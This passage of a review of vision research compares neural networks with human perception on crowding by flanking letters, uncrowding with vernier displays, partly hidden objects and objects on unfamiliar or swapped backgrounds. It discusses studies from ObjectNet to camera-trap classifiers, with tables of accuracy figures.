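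A much deeper network, DenseNet-121, did better. In one test with a single flanker, its accuracy fell from 96% to 89% when the flanker was in the lower half of the image and to 95% when it was in the upper half. Distant flankers did no harm. But with a flanker on each side, accuracy stayed below the level for isolated letters even at 45 pixels. The images in these tests lost detail towards the edges, to imitate human vision. Without that loss, flankers generally did much less harm, and in one case a flanker raised accuracy.

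The table compares the networks with what Lonnqvist and colleagues report about people.

| Feature | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the flankers away | Full recovery at about half the eccentricity | Slight improvement in most tests, often without full recovery |
| Flankers of the opposite shade | Less crowding | No consistent effect |
| Size of the letters | No effect | Effects that differ from network to network |
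| Flankers in line with the centre, or at right angles to that line | More crowding in line | The same, but weaker |
| Flanker on the inner or outer side | Outer does more harm | Inner does more harm |
| Wrong answers | Often the flanker's name | The flanker's name hardly more often than any other letter |

Some of these differences may come from training rather than from how the networks work. Every training picture of a letter showed it surrounded by empty grey, whereas the people in crowding experiments have spent years reading letters in words. Lonnqvist and colleagues found direct evidence that training matters. In their tests, flankers below the target impaired recognition more than flankers above it. When they trained a network with the photographs of places upside down, the results for the two halves were almost equal, at 59.4% and 59.7%. They suspect that the lower halves of the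 original photographs contained more useful detail and that the network had learned to rely more on that region.

They also doubt that Volokitin and colleagues showed crowding, since a network that repeatedly samples the centre may favour whatever is there. This objection is fair for the network with the sharp centre, but it does not apply to the standard network, which had no such preference and still lost accuracy.

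The networks show "crowding" in the sense that they fail to recognise a fully visible target when a neighbour appears. But there is little evidence that this failure has the same cause as crowding in people, because most of the signs that identify crowding in people are missing. Bouma's rule can't even apply to a standard convolutional network, which has no point of gaze and performs the same at any position. The term is also too narrow for the five-layer network, since flankers disrupted it at every distance tested. "Sensitivity to clutter" would describe that result better.

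### When more flankers help

Experiments with a shape called a vernier show that distant objects can affect how well people see a target, contrary to what Bouma's rule suggests, and that adding flankers can help. A vernier consists of two short vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways shift between them, and people have to report the direction of the shift. A square around the vernier makes this much harder. But when more squares stand in a row to the left and right of the first, people do almost as well as with no squares. Replacing some of the added squares with stars makes the task hard again.

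This recovery is called uncrowding. Doerig, Bornet and colleagues report in *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing* that it can depend on shapes as far as 8.5 degrees from the vernier, a distance about 150 times the vernier's size. A common explanation is that the brain groups the squares into one row, which leaves the vernier as a separate object. An earlier paper by Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019), supports this explanation. They tested many models of crowding on forty such displays and concluded that simple pooling cannot account for the results, while adding some form of grouping helps.

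Grouping seems to take time. Doerig, Schmittwilken and colleagues (2020), in *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, showed people a vernier between two lines or between two drawings of boxes for 20 to 640 milliseconds. Both kinds of flanker caused crowding at short durations. Showing the display for longer than about 100 milliseconds improved performance with the boxes but not with the lines. *Dynamics of vision* describes only a slight benefit from longer viewing when the flankers are two lines.

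Doerig and colleagues looked for uncrowding in AlexNet, the deeper ResNet-50, and a version of ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture. They kept the networks' weights fixed and trained a small program at each layer to identify the vernier's direction from that layer's responses. The vernier was apart from the shapes during this training and inside them during the tests. Across 72 arrangements, adding one flanker lowered accuracy, and adding more flankers of the same shape never restored it. When the researchers covered parts of the display with noise, it made much difference only near the vernier.

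Doerig and colleagues conclude that networks which process an image in a single pass cannot produce uncrowding, however they are trained. They argue that such networks keep merging the target's features with those of its neighbours, so every added flanker increases the interference. They propose using capsule networks instead, which divide their units into small groups, called capsules, that each represent one feature or object. Lower capsules repeatedly predict what the higher ones should represent, and the network strengthens the interpretation that most predictions support. If many predictions point to a row of squares, the row is represented by its own capsule and stops interfering with the vernier.

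The capsule networks learned verniers and groups of shapes from separate pictures, but still showed both crowding and uncrowding when the two appeared together. Replacing the capsules with an ordinary layer, or with layers that had feedback but no grouping, removed the uncrowding. This supports the idea that grouping matters more than feedback itself. But the capsule networks were small, and the method takes too much computation for collections such as ImageNet.

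A newer experiment undermines the broader claim. In *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration*, Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2025) point out that an experiment with fixed weights shows what a network has already learned, not what it could learn. They used VGG19, a single-pass convolutional network, and again kept the vernier apart from the shapes during training. With its weights fixed, VGG19 performed at chance with any flanker present. After they retrained the whole network, its best run did very well on the vernier alone, worse with one flanker, and progressively better as more flankers were added.

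This result shows that a single-pass network can learn to uncrowd, but the effect was unreliable. Of eight training runs, one failed altogether and only about two of the others showed clear uncrowding. AlexNet never learned to judge a vernier inside a flanker, even when trained on exactly such pictures, perhaps because its first layer samples the image too coarsely. Ordinary training on photographs does not seem to encourage uncrowding.

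Later experiments have confirmed the early finding that flankers lower accuracy, but they mostly tested old designs, such as VGG19, whose family dates from 2014. Crowding tests on vision transformers are hard to find. *Global information processing in feedforward deep networks* (2022), a conference abstract, reports that CLIP models with attention, trained on about 400 million images, still showed no uncrowding. In 2025, Doshi and colleagues tested a vision transformer, but only on the related task of detecting whether 12 small striped patches among 256 lined up to form a curve. It was right at most 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, whereas a retrained AlexNet reached 94%. In both studies, the researchers trained only a simple readout on the transformer's existing responses. VGG19 had also failed under that procedure, so neither result shows what a transformer could learn.

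## What happens when part of the object is hidden?

A flanker leaves the target intact, but a cushion lying across a banana hides part of the banana and adds its own edges and texture to the scene. Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, treat the lost information and the distracting pattern as separate causes of error. A better program could learn to ignore the cushion, but it could only guess at the hidden part of the banana.

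### Separating the two effects

Covering part of an object with a plain grey patch removes evidence and adds little else. If a patch of leaves with the same outline over the same part reduces accuracy further, the extra loss comes from the leaves' pattern. Gijzen and colleagues made this comparison with photographs of 196 kinds of car, using irregular blotches filled with grey, foliage, smoke or rubble. Their classifier, a large transformer further trained on fully visible cars, lost more accuracy to foliage and rubble than to grey or smoke. They also mapped the regions that most influenced its answers. These stayed on the visible parts of the car with grey patches, but often moved to the cover itself with foliage and rubble.

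However, the colour of a plain patch can also affect recognition. *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* describes a test with evenly spaced stripes that were black, the main colour of the object, or a colour from the surrounding scene. Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones. People did slightly better with black stripes (87.36% correct) than with scene-coloured ones (85.49%). Black stripes probably create strong edges that the early layers of a network respond to, while stripes that match the background are harder for people to see as separate from the object. This is modest evidence, because the human difference is under two points and the test used only 80 photographs. But if even a black patch adds distracting edges, comparing a textured patch with a black one underestimates how much harm the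 cover does.

People can recognise a partly hidden object more easily when they can see what is covering it. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed people some objects partly covered by a black surface and others as fragments with nothing in front. People recognised more of the objects behind the surface. A likely reason is that a visible cover explains why the outline stops where it does, whereas a fragment on its own could be a complete object with an odd shape.

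### Recognition from small fragments

In their main experiment, Tang and colleagues used the harder loose fragments. They showed 21 people pictures of 325 animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, with only randomly chosen parts visible. Each picture appeared for between 25 and 150 milliseconds, and participants chose one of the five categories. They were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible. With about 10% visible, they were still right 59% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

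On some trials a noise pattern replaced the picture, a technique called backward masking. The first wave of signals passes through the brain's visual areas within about 150 milliseconds, and the noise is thought to disrupt any processing that continues after that wave. The noise impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest exposure, but it greatly reduced accuracy for fragments at exposures of up to 100 milliseconds.

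Tang and colleagues infer that fragments need extra processing, probably through recurrent connections, which carry signals sideways or back to earlier stages. Electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy recorded later responses to fragments than to whole objects. The later the response to a picture, the more the noise tended to impair its recognition, though the correlation was only 0.37 and came from two electrodes. *Beyond core object recognition* also concludes that recurrent processing plays a major role, based on magnetic recordings of brain activity, masking and computer models.

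To see whether such connections would help a program, Tang and colleagues first trained a simple readout on AlexNet's responses to whole objects and tested it on fragments of other objects. Whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, the model did clearly worse than people. They then added a Hopfield network, an old design for a memory that completes partial patterns, to a late layer of 4,096 units.

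1. The responses of the layer to the whole objects determine the connections between its units. Each of these patterns becomes a resting state, which the network does not leave once it has reached it.
2. A fragment produces a different pattern, which serves as the starting state.
3. Every unit recalculates its value from a weighted sum of all the units, and this repeats until the pattern settles.
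4. The readout names the category of the final pattern.

If a fragment of a chair puts the network in a state close to its pattern for a whole chair, repeated updates can complete the pattern. Average accuracy on fragments rose to 57%, significantly higher than that of AlexNet alone. Feeding in the noise pattern after only two updates reduced accuracy to 37%, much as the noise had disrupted recognition in people.

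The added network had an advantage because it stored patterns of the whole objects whose fragments it later had to complete. But familiarity with the whole objects was not enough by itself. When Tang and colleagues retrained AlexNet on all 325 of them, it got no better at recognising them from small fragments.

### Covering an object with other objects

Completing a partly hidden pattern is harder when whatever covers it has its own pattern. In *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019) pasted two to four objects, such as animals or furniture, over the vehicles in 500 photographs. In 77% of the pictures, these objects hid between 60% and 80% of the vehicle. The networks trained only on unobstructed vehicles and had to classify each vehicle as an aeroplane, bicycle, bus, car or motorbike.

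| | Accuracy without cover (%) | Accuracy with cover (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | not tested | 93.3 |
| VGG16 | 94.7 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 90.1 | 54.0 |
| AlexNet | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| AlexNet with a Hopfield network | 77.7 | 46.0 |

Each vehicle appeared both with and without its cover, so this is a paired test. The three ordinary networks have context gaps of 32 to 40 points. The Hopfield network raised accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% on plain masks like those in the earlier work, but lowered it from 48.6% to 46.0% with real objects in front. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a plain mask mostly silences units, and the memory can fill in the missing activity. A cat in front of a car also activates units that respond to fur, so the memory starts from a misleading pattern. They also mention a simpler possibility, that their photographs were too varied for such a small memory to store.

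The reported human accuracy is probably too high. The 25 participants had unlimited time, a red box marked the target, and they could type any name. Zhu and colleagues then discarded 5,359 answers that fitted none of the five categories or more than one. Counting all of those as errors would lower human accuracy to about 73%, which is still higher than the accuracy of every network in the table. That count would be too harsh on people, because the networks could not give an answer outside the five categories.

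### Is recurrent processing necessary?

A larger comparison has since weakened the case that recognising hidden objects requires recurrent connections. In *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*, Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) trained 23 network designs on small pictures of two overlapping items, such as a bag in front of a pullover. The front item hid between half and three quarters of the other. Recurrent networks did better than single-pass networks with the same number of layers, but a single-pass network with twelve convolutional layers came close to the best recurrent one. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of successive processing steps, whether these came from more layers or from repeated use of the same layers. Tang and colleagues had already noted that a fixed number of repeats can be unfolded into extra layers.

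Kang and colleagues also found that networks can use the object in front to help recognize the one it partly hides. Recurrent networks named the rear object more accurately when they had to name the front one first than when they had to name only the rear one. Much of this benefit disappeared when they named the rear object first. In another test, the researchers let the network process the front object, then replaced its internal state with one from a picture with a different front object. Accuracy on the rear object fell. The network had apparently been using information about the front object to account for the missing parts of the rear one, which Kang and colleagues call "explaining-away". Single-pass networks also benefited when they named the front object at an earlier layer than the rear one.

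People may do something similar. In an online experiment, participants first saw a single object and then a picture in which one object partly hid another. They named the hidden object correctly 76.5% of the time when the first picture had shown the object in front, and 72.5% when it had shown a random object. The experiment had no condition without a first picture, so some of the difference may have come from the random object misleading people. Only 41 of the 182 participants passed the quality checks, which is another reason for caution.

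### Naturally hidden objects

*Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* (Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues, 2024) used about 88,000 pictures from videos in which objects hid one another naturally, rather than pasting animals and furniture over vehicles, which they rarely cover in ordinary life. Each picture is cropped around one object from one of 23 classes, including parrots, zebras and people. The models had already learned from ImageNet, and their further training on the new classes used only fully visible objects.

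For the human comparison, Kassaw and colleagues selected 552 pictures that were neither small nor blurred, and 20 people each classified 200 of them. Participants chose from a series of menus, so they did not have to remember all 23 classes. A cross marked the centre of the picture, where the target usually was. The results below, in per cent, exclude two unusually inaccurate participants.

| | Nothing hidden | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden |
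|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.7 | 86.2 | 80.0 |
| Swin with Mixup (transformer) | 94.0 | 83.7 | 77.2 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 84.2 | 78.3 | 72.3 |
| ResNeXt-50 (convolutional) | 79.9 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 76.1 | 69.6 | 58.7 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 75.5 | 67.4 | 55.4 |

Mixup trains a network on blended pairs of pictures. Trained this way, the transformer Swin came within 2.5 points of people when up to half of the object was hidden, and within 2.8 points when more was hidden. Each comparison used 184 pictures, so these differences amount to about five pictures each and could easily be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues found a far larger gap, 30 points or more, with older networks and covers pasted onto the pictures.

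People also lost almost 15 points between the first column and the last, so much of the loss probably comes from what the pictures no longer show rather than from a weakness of the models. But the columns contain different pictures, so the losses are not exact context gaps. The test may also have been too easy in places, because Kassaw and colleagues did not separate out objects hidden by others of the same class. If one cat sits in front of another, a model that recognises only the front cat still gives the right label for the rear one.

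The transformers did best, but they already had most of their lead when nothing was hidden. On the full set of test pictures, Swin with Mixup beat ResNeXt-50 by 8.3 points when nothing was hidden and by 10.1 when more than half of the object was. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that none of their models had a particular advantage with partly hidden objects, and that a model's accuracy on fully visible objects predicted its rank on partly hidden ones fairly well. CompositionalNet came last on the full test, although its convolutional design is meant to ignore whatever covers an object.

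### Do artificial patches predict natural occlusion?

Artificial patches are easy to add, and researchers can control exactly how much they hide. To check whether they are a fair substitute for natural occlusion, Kassaw and colleagues added boxes and pasted objects to their fully visible pictures and tested 14 combinations of model and training method. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of these combinations. More than half of the object is hidden in every column except the first.

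| | Nothing hidden | Natural cover | Black boxes | Zebra-pattern boxes | Pasted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 46.8 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 |
| ViT | 80.0 | 47.7 | 25.8 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| DeiT | 86.2 | 57.4 | 74.8 | 35.9 | 73.1 |
| Swin | 89.1 | 59.4 | 78.5 | 76.2 | 69.8 |

The sizes of the losses do not carry over from black boxes to natural covers. Swin lost about 11 points with black boxes and about 30 with natural covers. This may be partly because the two tests differ in more than the cover. Adding a box changes nothing else in the picture, whereas a naturally hidden object is more likely to be in a crowded scene or far from the camera. The natural figure would then overstate the effect of hiding alone, and the box figure is a poor guide to performance in such scenes.

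Kassaw and colleagues argue that artificial covers are still good enough for ranking models. A statistical test showed that the rankings under six kinds of cover agreed far more than chance would predict, but this is a low standard that only rules out unrelated rankings. ViT, one of the first vision transformers, ranked eighth of the 14 models when natural covers hid up to half of the object, but last with every artificial cover. DeiT handled black boxes well but lost half of its accuracy when the boxes had zebra stripes. Artificial covers can therefore show broad differences between families of models, but choosing between two models requires pictures with natural covers, or at least several kinds of artificial cover.

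### Fences, leaves and thin lines

The shape of the cover matters as well as how much it hides. A fence may hide as much of a dog as a box would, but it divides the dog into many small pieces. Kassaw and colleagues tested Swin and people on objects behind solid grey boxes or grids of thin lines. Under heavy cover, Swin recognised objects behind boxes nearly as well as people did, but it did much worse than people when the objects were behind lines. The researchers reported a difference of about 9 per cent between the two kinds of cover, although only five people took part.

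The same pattern appeared with scattered squares of different sizes that hid equal amounts of the picture. Squares four pixels wide or smaller impaired Swin's recognition more, relative to people's, than squares of eight or sixteen pixels. Swin's own patches are typically four pixels wide. A large square covers some patches completely and leaves others clean, so attention can give the covered ones little weight. Very small squares cover part of almost every patch, leaving almost no clean ones to use.

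Thin covers seem to be even harder for convolutional networks, perhaps because the lines cross many of the small regions their first layers examine. In the experiment with coloured stripes, the transformer ViT named 71 of the 80 objects correctly in every condition, while the convolutional ResNet-101 did so for only 18. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports that the two families were about equally accurate on fully visible vehicles, but transformers did substantially better when the vehicles were behind scattered covers such as grids and rain. Transformers therefore have an advantage specific to hidden objects, at least with some covers, that did not show up with the natural pictures.

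### Have people simply had more practice?

People see partly hidden objects all their lives. Tang et al., Zhu et al. and Kassaw et al. all excluded pictures of such objects when they trained their programs for the task, so people might do better because they have had more practice rather than because they have a better way of seeing. ImageNet photographs contain some partly hidden objects, but comparatively few.

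Tang and colleagues tested this objection with unfamiliar shapes. People could still sort them into categories when only small parts were visible, although they had never seen those shapes hidden before. This rules out practice with each particular kind of object as the explanation, but people may still have acquired a general skill from seeing thousands of other things disappear behind furniture and trees. Zhu and colleagues defend their training method on different grounds, arguing that objects can hide one another in so many ways that no training set could include them all. That is a good reason to test programs on unfamiliar covers, but the comparison with people is still unequal.

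More recent work suggests that experience explains much of the ability to recognize partly hidden objects. Kang and colleagues' deep single-pass networks did well after training on such objects. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues broke the outlines of everyday objects into short fragments and tested 50 people and 1,038 models. With 35% of the fragments left, people chose the right category out of 12 about half the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Most models were barely above chance, even with a readout trained on fragmented pictures. A model's accuracy correlated strongly (0.81) with the number of images it had learned from, and the type of network mattered much less. Models trained on about five billion images approached human accuracy, and GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, nearly matched it.

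The largest training sets also go with larger models, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of experience. The fragments had no object in front of them, so the experiment tests recognition from reduced evidence but not the ability to ignore a distracting object that covers part of the target. Still, these results make it hard to argue that artificial networks need a special human mechanism to recognise an incomplete object.

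### How large is the gap now?

For natural covers, the best direct comparison is still the one by Kassaw and colleagues, in which Swin, a good transformer, scored less than three points below people. Swin dates from 2021, so current models may have closed that gap, but the newer studies aren't enough to tell. In the one with coloured stripes, for example, people only had to answer a same-or-different question, while the models had to choose among 1,000 labels. The small gap is also an average over only 23 classes, and the gap is larger for thin covers.

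Detectors face a further problem because they have to find a particular object as well as name its class. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tests whether the confidence of three recent detectors shows that a target is hidden when robots handle objects in clutter. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation of hidden from visible targets and 0.5 is chance, OWLv2 scored 0.76, Grounding DINO 0.50 and SAM 3 only 0.46. One reason confidence can fail to reveal a hidden target is that another object of the same class can produce a confident detection. A robot sent to fetch the mug behind a box may therefore get a high score from a different mug in plain view.

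## What happens when the surroundings are unfamiliar?

A fully visible mug can still be hard to recognise in an unusual place, because the surroundings are also evidence about what an object is. A small blurred shape is probably a computer mouse if it is next to a keyboard, but probably a bar of soap if it is beside a washbasin. A program that uses such evidence does better on usual scenes but makes more mistakes when an object is out of place, such as a bar of soap on a desk.

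Probability theory gives a rule for how much the surroundings should count. If the object must be either soap or a mouse, and the surroundings only affect how common each of them is, then

odds of soap = (how many times better the shape fits soap than a mouse) × (bars of soap per mouse in such places)

Suppose desks hold 99 computer mice for every bar of soap. If a blurred shape fits both equally well, the odds of soap are 1 to 99, and "mouse" is the best answer. If a sharp picture fits soap 10,000 times better, the odds are about 101 to 1 in favour of soap, and the desk hardly affects the answer. A program that weighs evidence well should therefore misname blurred soap on a desk but recognise clear soap there. It also needs accurate estimates of how common each object is in the place where people use it, and it can only learn these from its training pictures.

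### Animals at new camera sites

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to recognize 15 kinds of animal, using pictures from ten of the sites, then tested it on pictures the same cameras took on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

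| | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06 | 41.04 |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14 | 19.56 |

Cropping roughly halves the error rate at both familiar and new sites. The absolute gap between them shrinks from 22 percentage points to 11, but the relative gap grows from 115% to 140%, so the error rate at new sites is still more than double the rate at familiar ones.

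One likely reason for the difference is that every site has its own mix of species. A classifier can learn to associate a particular group of rocks with the animal that usually walks past them, but this association is useless or misleading elsewhere. A new site also brings a different camera angle, different light and sometimes a different type of camera, which change how the animal itself looks in the image. The experiment therefore measures how much worse a classifier does at a new site, and the change of background accounts for only part of that drop.

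More training pictures from the same sites barely improved accuracy at new sites. Using all the available pictures from each site instead of a quarter of them raised it by less than three points. Beery and colleagues also estimate that a species needs about 20 times as many training pictures to reach the same error rate at new sites as at familiar ones, although this estimate relies on lines that fit their data loosely.

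Detectors lost less accuracy at unfamiliar sites. Their average precision, a score that reflects both missed animals and false alarms, fell from about 77% to 71%. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers took the most confident detection from each burst of pictures. In *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) therefore propose using a general detector to find the animals and training only the classifier on local pictures. They report that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, partly because the region has species that were missing from the classifier's training data. *WildIng* (2026) uses the pictures from the American Southwest to test wildlife models across regions.

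### Swapping the backgrounds

Researchers can separate the effect of the background from the effects of light and camera angle by keeping the object and replacing everything else. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They also made pictures of the background alone by covering the object with repeated strips of its surroundings.

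The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of four ResNet-50 convolutional networks. Two learned from ordinary photographs, and a third from objects on random backgrounds. For the fourth, Xiao and colleagues put the classes in a fixed order and gave every object a background from the next class, so that every dog, for example, might appear where birds usually do. The network in the first column had about four times as many training pictures as the others.

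| Test pictures | Ordinary, large set | Ordinary, small set | Random backgrounds | Next class's backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 96.3 | 86.0 | 73.2 | 52.3 |
| Background from the same class | 89.9 | 73.8 | 71.3 | 48.5 |
| Background from a random class | 75.6 | 53.6 | 71.5 | 53.3 |
| Background from the next class | 71.2 | 48.8 | 71.1 | 78.1 |
| Object on black | 84.1 | 63.2 | 74.9 | 59.6 |
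| Background alone | 43.6 | 40.5 | 14.6 | 8.2 |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time, so the backgrounds alone contain a good deal of information about the class. To measure the harm from a wrong background, Xiao and colleagues compare accuracy when objects are pasted onto random backgrounds with accuracy when they are pasted onto other backgrounds from their own class. The difference is 14.3 points in the first column. Rough edges cannot explain it, because both kinds of image involve cutting and pasting.

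The network also scored 8.5 points higher with a black background than with a random one. Losing the usual surroundings therefore explains only part of the harm, and the rest comes from surroundings that suggest another class. A black background is itself unusual for a network trained on photographs, so the harm from misleading surroundings may be larger than 8.5 points.

The last column shows that a network's use of backgrounds depends closely on its training pictures. The network trained only on objects placed on the next class's background did best with those combinations and lost almost 26 points on ordinary photographs. When given only a background, it did worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned to answer with the class before the one the background belonged to.

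Xiao and colleagues also tested five networks trained on all of ImageNet. The most accurate network lost 7.8 points of accuracy when a random background replaced one from the correct class, and the least accurate lost 13.6. The more accurate networks also tended to classify more images correctly from the background alone. They seem to use the surroundings better without depending on them more.

These figures are averages over random backgrounds, and backgrounds chosen to mislead a network can cause many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead. The most misleading background from the insect photographs made a network label up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

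### Degrees of mismatch

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested whether accuracy depends on how much an object mismatches its background. For example, a wolf is less surprising on a background meant for a dog than in a bathtub. The researchers removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the holes with an image-editing program and pasted in objects from other classes.

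Bersch and colleagues measured mismatch using trained classifiers. A classifier's last layer has a list of weights for each class, and related classes, such as two kinds of bird, tend to have similar lists. The distance between two classes is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them. If a background used to contain a hen, they could then rank every other class by its distance from "hen".

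Accuracy fell steadily as this distance grew in all 35 models tested, which included convolutional networks, transformers and versions of CLIP. It was 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant classes than for the closest. Controlling for the object's size and position and for visible edges around it did not eliminate the loss. Sensitivity to the background is therefore not confined to the older networks that Xiao and colleagues tested.

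The steady decline depends on how one measures distance. When Bersch and colleagues used a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings, the curve had a different shape. Their result therefore concerns what classifiers treat as related, which may differ from what a person would find odd. For a minority of backgrounds, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew. These were more often places that people had built or furnished, while natural scenes were the main cause of lower accuracy. Bersch and colleagues suggest that natural scenes look more alike and so create stronger expectations.

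### An elephant in the living room

A detector produces results for every object in a scene, so one unfamiliar object could affect many results. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it at various positions in a photograph of a living room. They then ran one of the most accurate detectors of the time on the edited images. It had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, including elephants.

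The detector missed the elephant at many positions. When it did detect the elephant, the label changed with position, and in one place the detector called it a chair. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it did not touch. At some positions the detector no longer found a cup and a book, and at another it relabeled a chair as a couch.

To find out how common such changes to the other objects were, Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pasted objects across 29 photographs in steps of five pixels. They matched boxes with the same label before and after pasting, and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below one half. By this standard, pasting changed the detection of the original objects at 20.6% of positions. But a pasted object often covers something, so some of these changes may be due to occlusion. When it covered none of the original objects, the figure was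 4.5%. A pasted object can therefore affect the detection of objects it doesn't cover, but this happens much less often than the pictures of the elephant suggest.

An elephant in a living room is an extreme case, and perhaps no detector should have to handle it. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore also copied objects to a new place within the same photograph, so that the scene contained no new kind of object. Similar errors occurred. For example, a detector labelled the foot of a copied cow near a television as a "remote". The pasted edges may still have contributed to these errors, since such sharp outlines are rare in natural photographs.

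In one picture, they traced the error to particular pixels. Another detector had labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra.

1. They blackened everything outside the detector's box, and the label was still "zebra".
2. They also blackened the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, and the label became "cat".
3. They then filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label became "dog".

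Pixels that were not part of the cat, both inside and outside the box, therefore affected its label. Rosenfeld and colleagues believe that such interference caused most of the errors they saw, but a single cat is weak evidence for that.

Newer detectors still miss objects in some places and not in others. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes tests of Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever a written prompt specifies. An image generator painted objects into street scenes, which should produce less obvious edges than cutting and pasting. Misses depended more on an object's location in the street than on what the object was. When the generator painted robots at random positions, for instance, the misses clustered. This resembles how detection of the elephant depended on its position, although distance from the camera and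 road texture could also produce such clusters.

### ObjectNet and the cropping dispute

ObjectNet's images have no pasted edges because people moved real objects into one of four kinds of room in their homes. Accuracy is 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but this comparison covers only the 113 classes that the two collections share.

Barbu and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the three things they varied. For one classifier, ResNet-152, they report that accuracy in the best and worst conditions differed by 15 points for the room, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. The room figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because they ranked the rooms separately for each class before averaging. ResNet-152 was right about 29% of the time, and each class had about 40 photographs per kind of room. Even if the room made no difference, the best and worst of four such samples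 would differ by roughly 15 points by chance. This analysis therefore can't show that the room affected accuracy, though it may have.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the classifiers had been tested on whole scenes with several objects, although they had learned from pictures that mostly showed one. When he cropped the photographs to a box around the object, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, which seems to account for at least half of the drop. However, his scores for whole photographs were lower than those Barbu and colleagues had published, possibly because he did not average the answers over several altered copies of each picture. Compared with the published scores, cropping recovered only 10 to 15 points.

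*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) confirms that cropping gives a solid improvement, so clutter and small objects contributed to the original result. But Borji calculates that even adding 25 points to the best published score would not have closed the gap to ImageNet. Cropping doesn't remove unusual rotations and viewpoints, or any background inside the box.

The original gap has since disappeared for the strongest models. For one of these, trained on 5.4 billion images, *Perception Encoder* reports 87.1% accuracy on ObjectNet's shared classes and 85.2% on ImageNet. The ObjectNet score is probably slightly inflated, because choosing among its shared classes is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000. But classifiers from 2018 had the same advantage and still did far worse on ObjectNet.

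Smaller models still score lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and improving their ImageNet scores does not always narrow the gap. In *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026), a small version of CLIP scored 64.4% on ImageNet and 54.7% on ObjectNet. Further training on captioned web images raised its ImageNet score to between 65.3% and 66.6%, depending on the method, but lowered its ObjectNet score to about 51%.

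### Is it a mistake to rely on the background?

Relying on the background can be a defect, if the program ignores an object in plain view, or a sensible use of evidence. Xiao and colleagues see some truth in both views, since people also use the surroundings, especially when an object is blurred. In their tests, the network trained on the small ordinary set needed the background to recognize the object in 35% of the pictures, while a misleading background caused errors in only about 3%. The 35% is probably too high, because they judged whether the object alone was enough by pasting it onto a random background, which may have misled the network. Still, the background clearly helped more than it harmed. Training a network on random backgrounds made it less dependent on them but lowered its score on ordinary photographs by almost 13 points.

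Results from tightly cropped pictures also support the favourable reading. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports that recent models performed much worse when given only a tight crop around each labelled object in ImageNet photographs. One model's performance dropped by 33.5%. Leaving some context around the object recovered about 10%. Some of the loss must have another cause, since many crops showed small objects that were not the main subject of the photograph.

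This seems to contradict Borji, who found that cropping helps, but the pictures differ. ImageNet's surroundings usually fit the object, while ObjectNet's are random and often contain other things that a classifier could name. Cropping also enlarges the object, which matters more when it starts out small. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) proposes separating these effects by giving the classifier the crop without enlarging it, so that any gain comes mainly from removing the background.

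The rule for soap and mice suggests a more direct test, which is to change the background while varying how clearly the object can be seen. If a program weighs evidence well, the background should matter less as the object becomes clearer. In Fatima and colleagues' experiment with pasted objects, the loss from a foreign background shrank as the object grew, but it was still about 25 points for a large object in the centre of the picture. This suggests the model gave the background too much weight, although the visible seams may have contributed to the loss.

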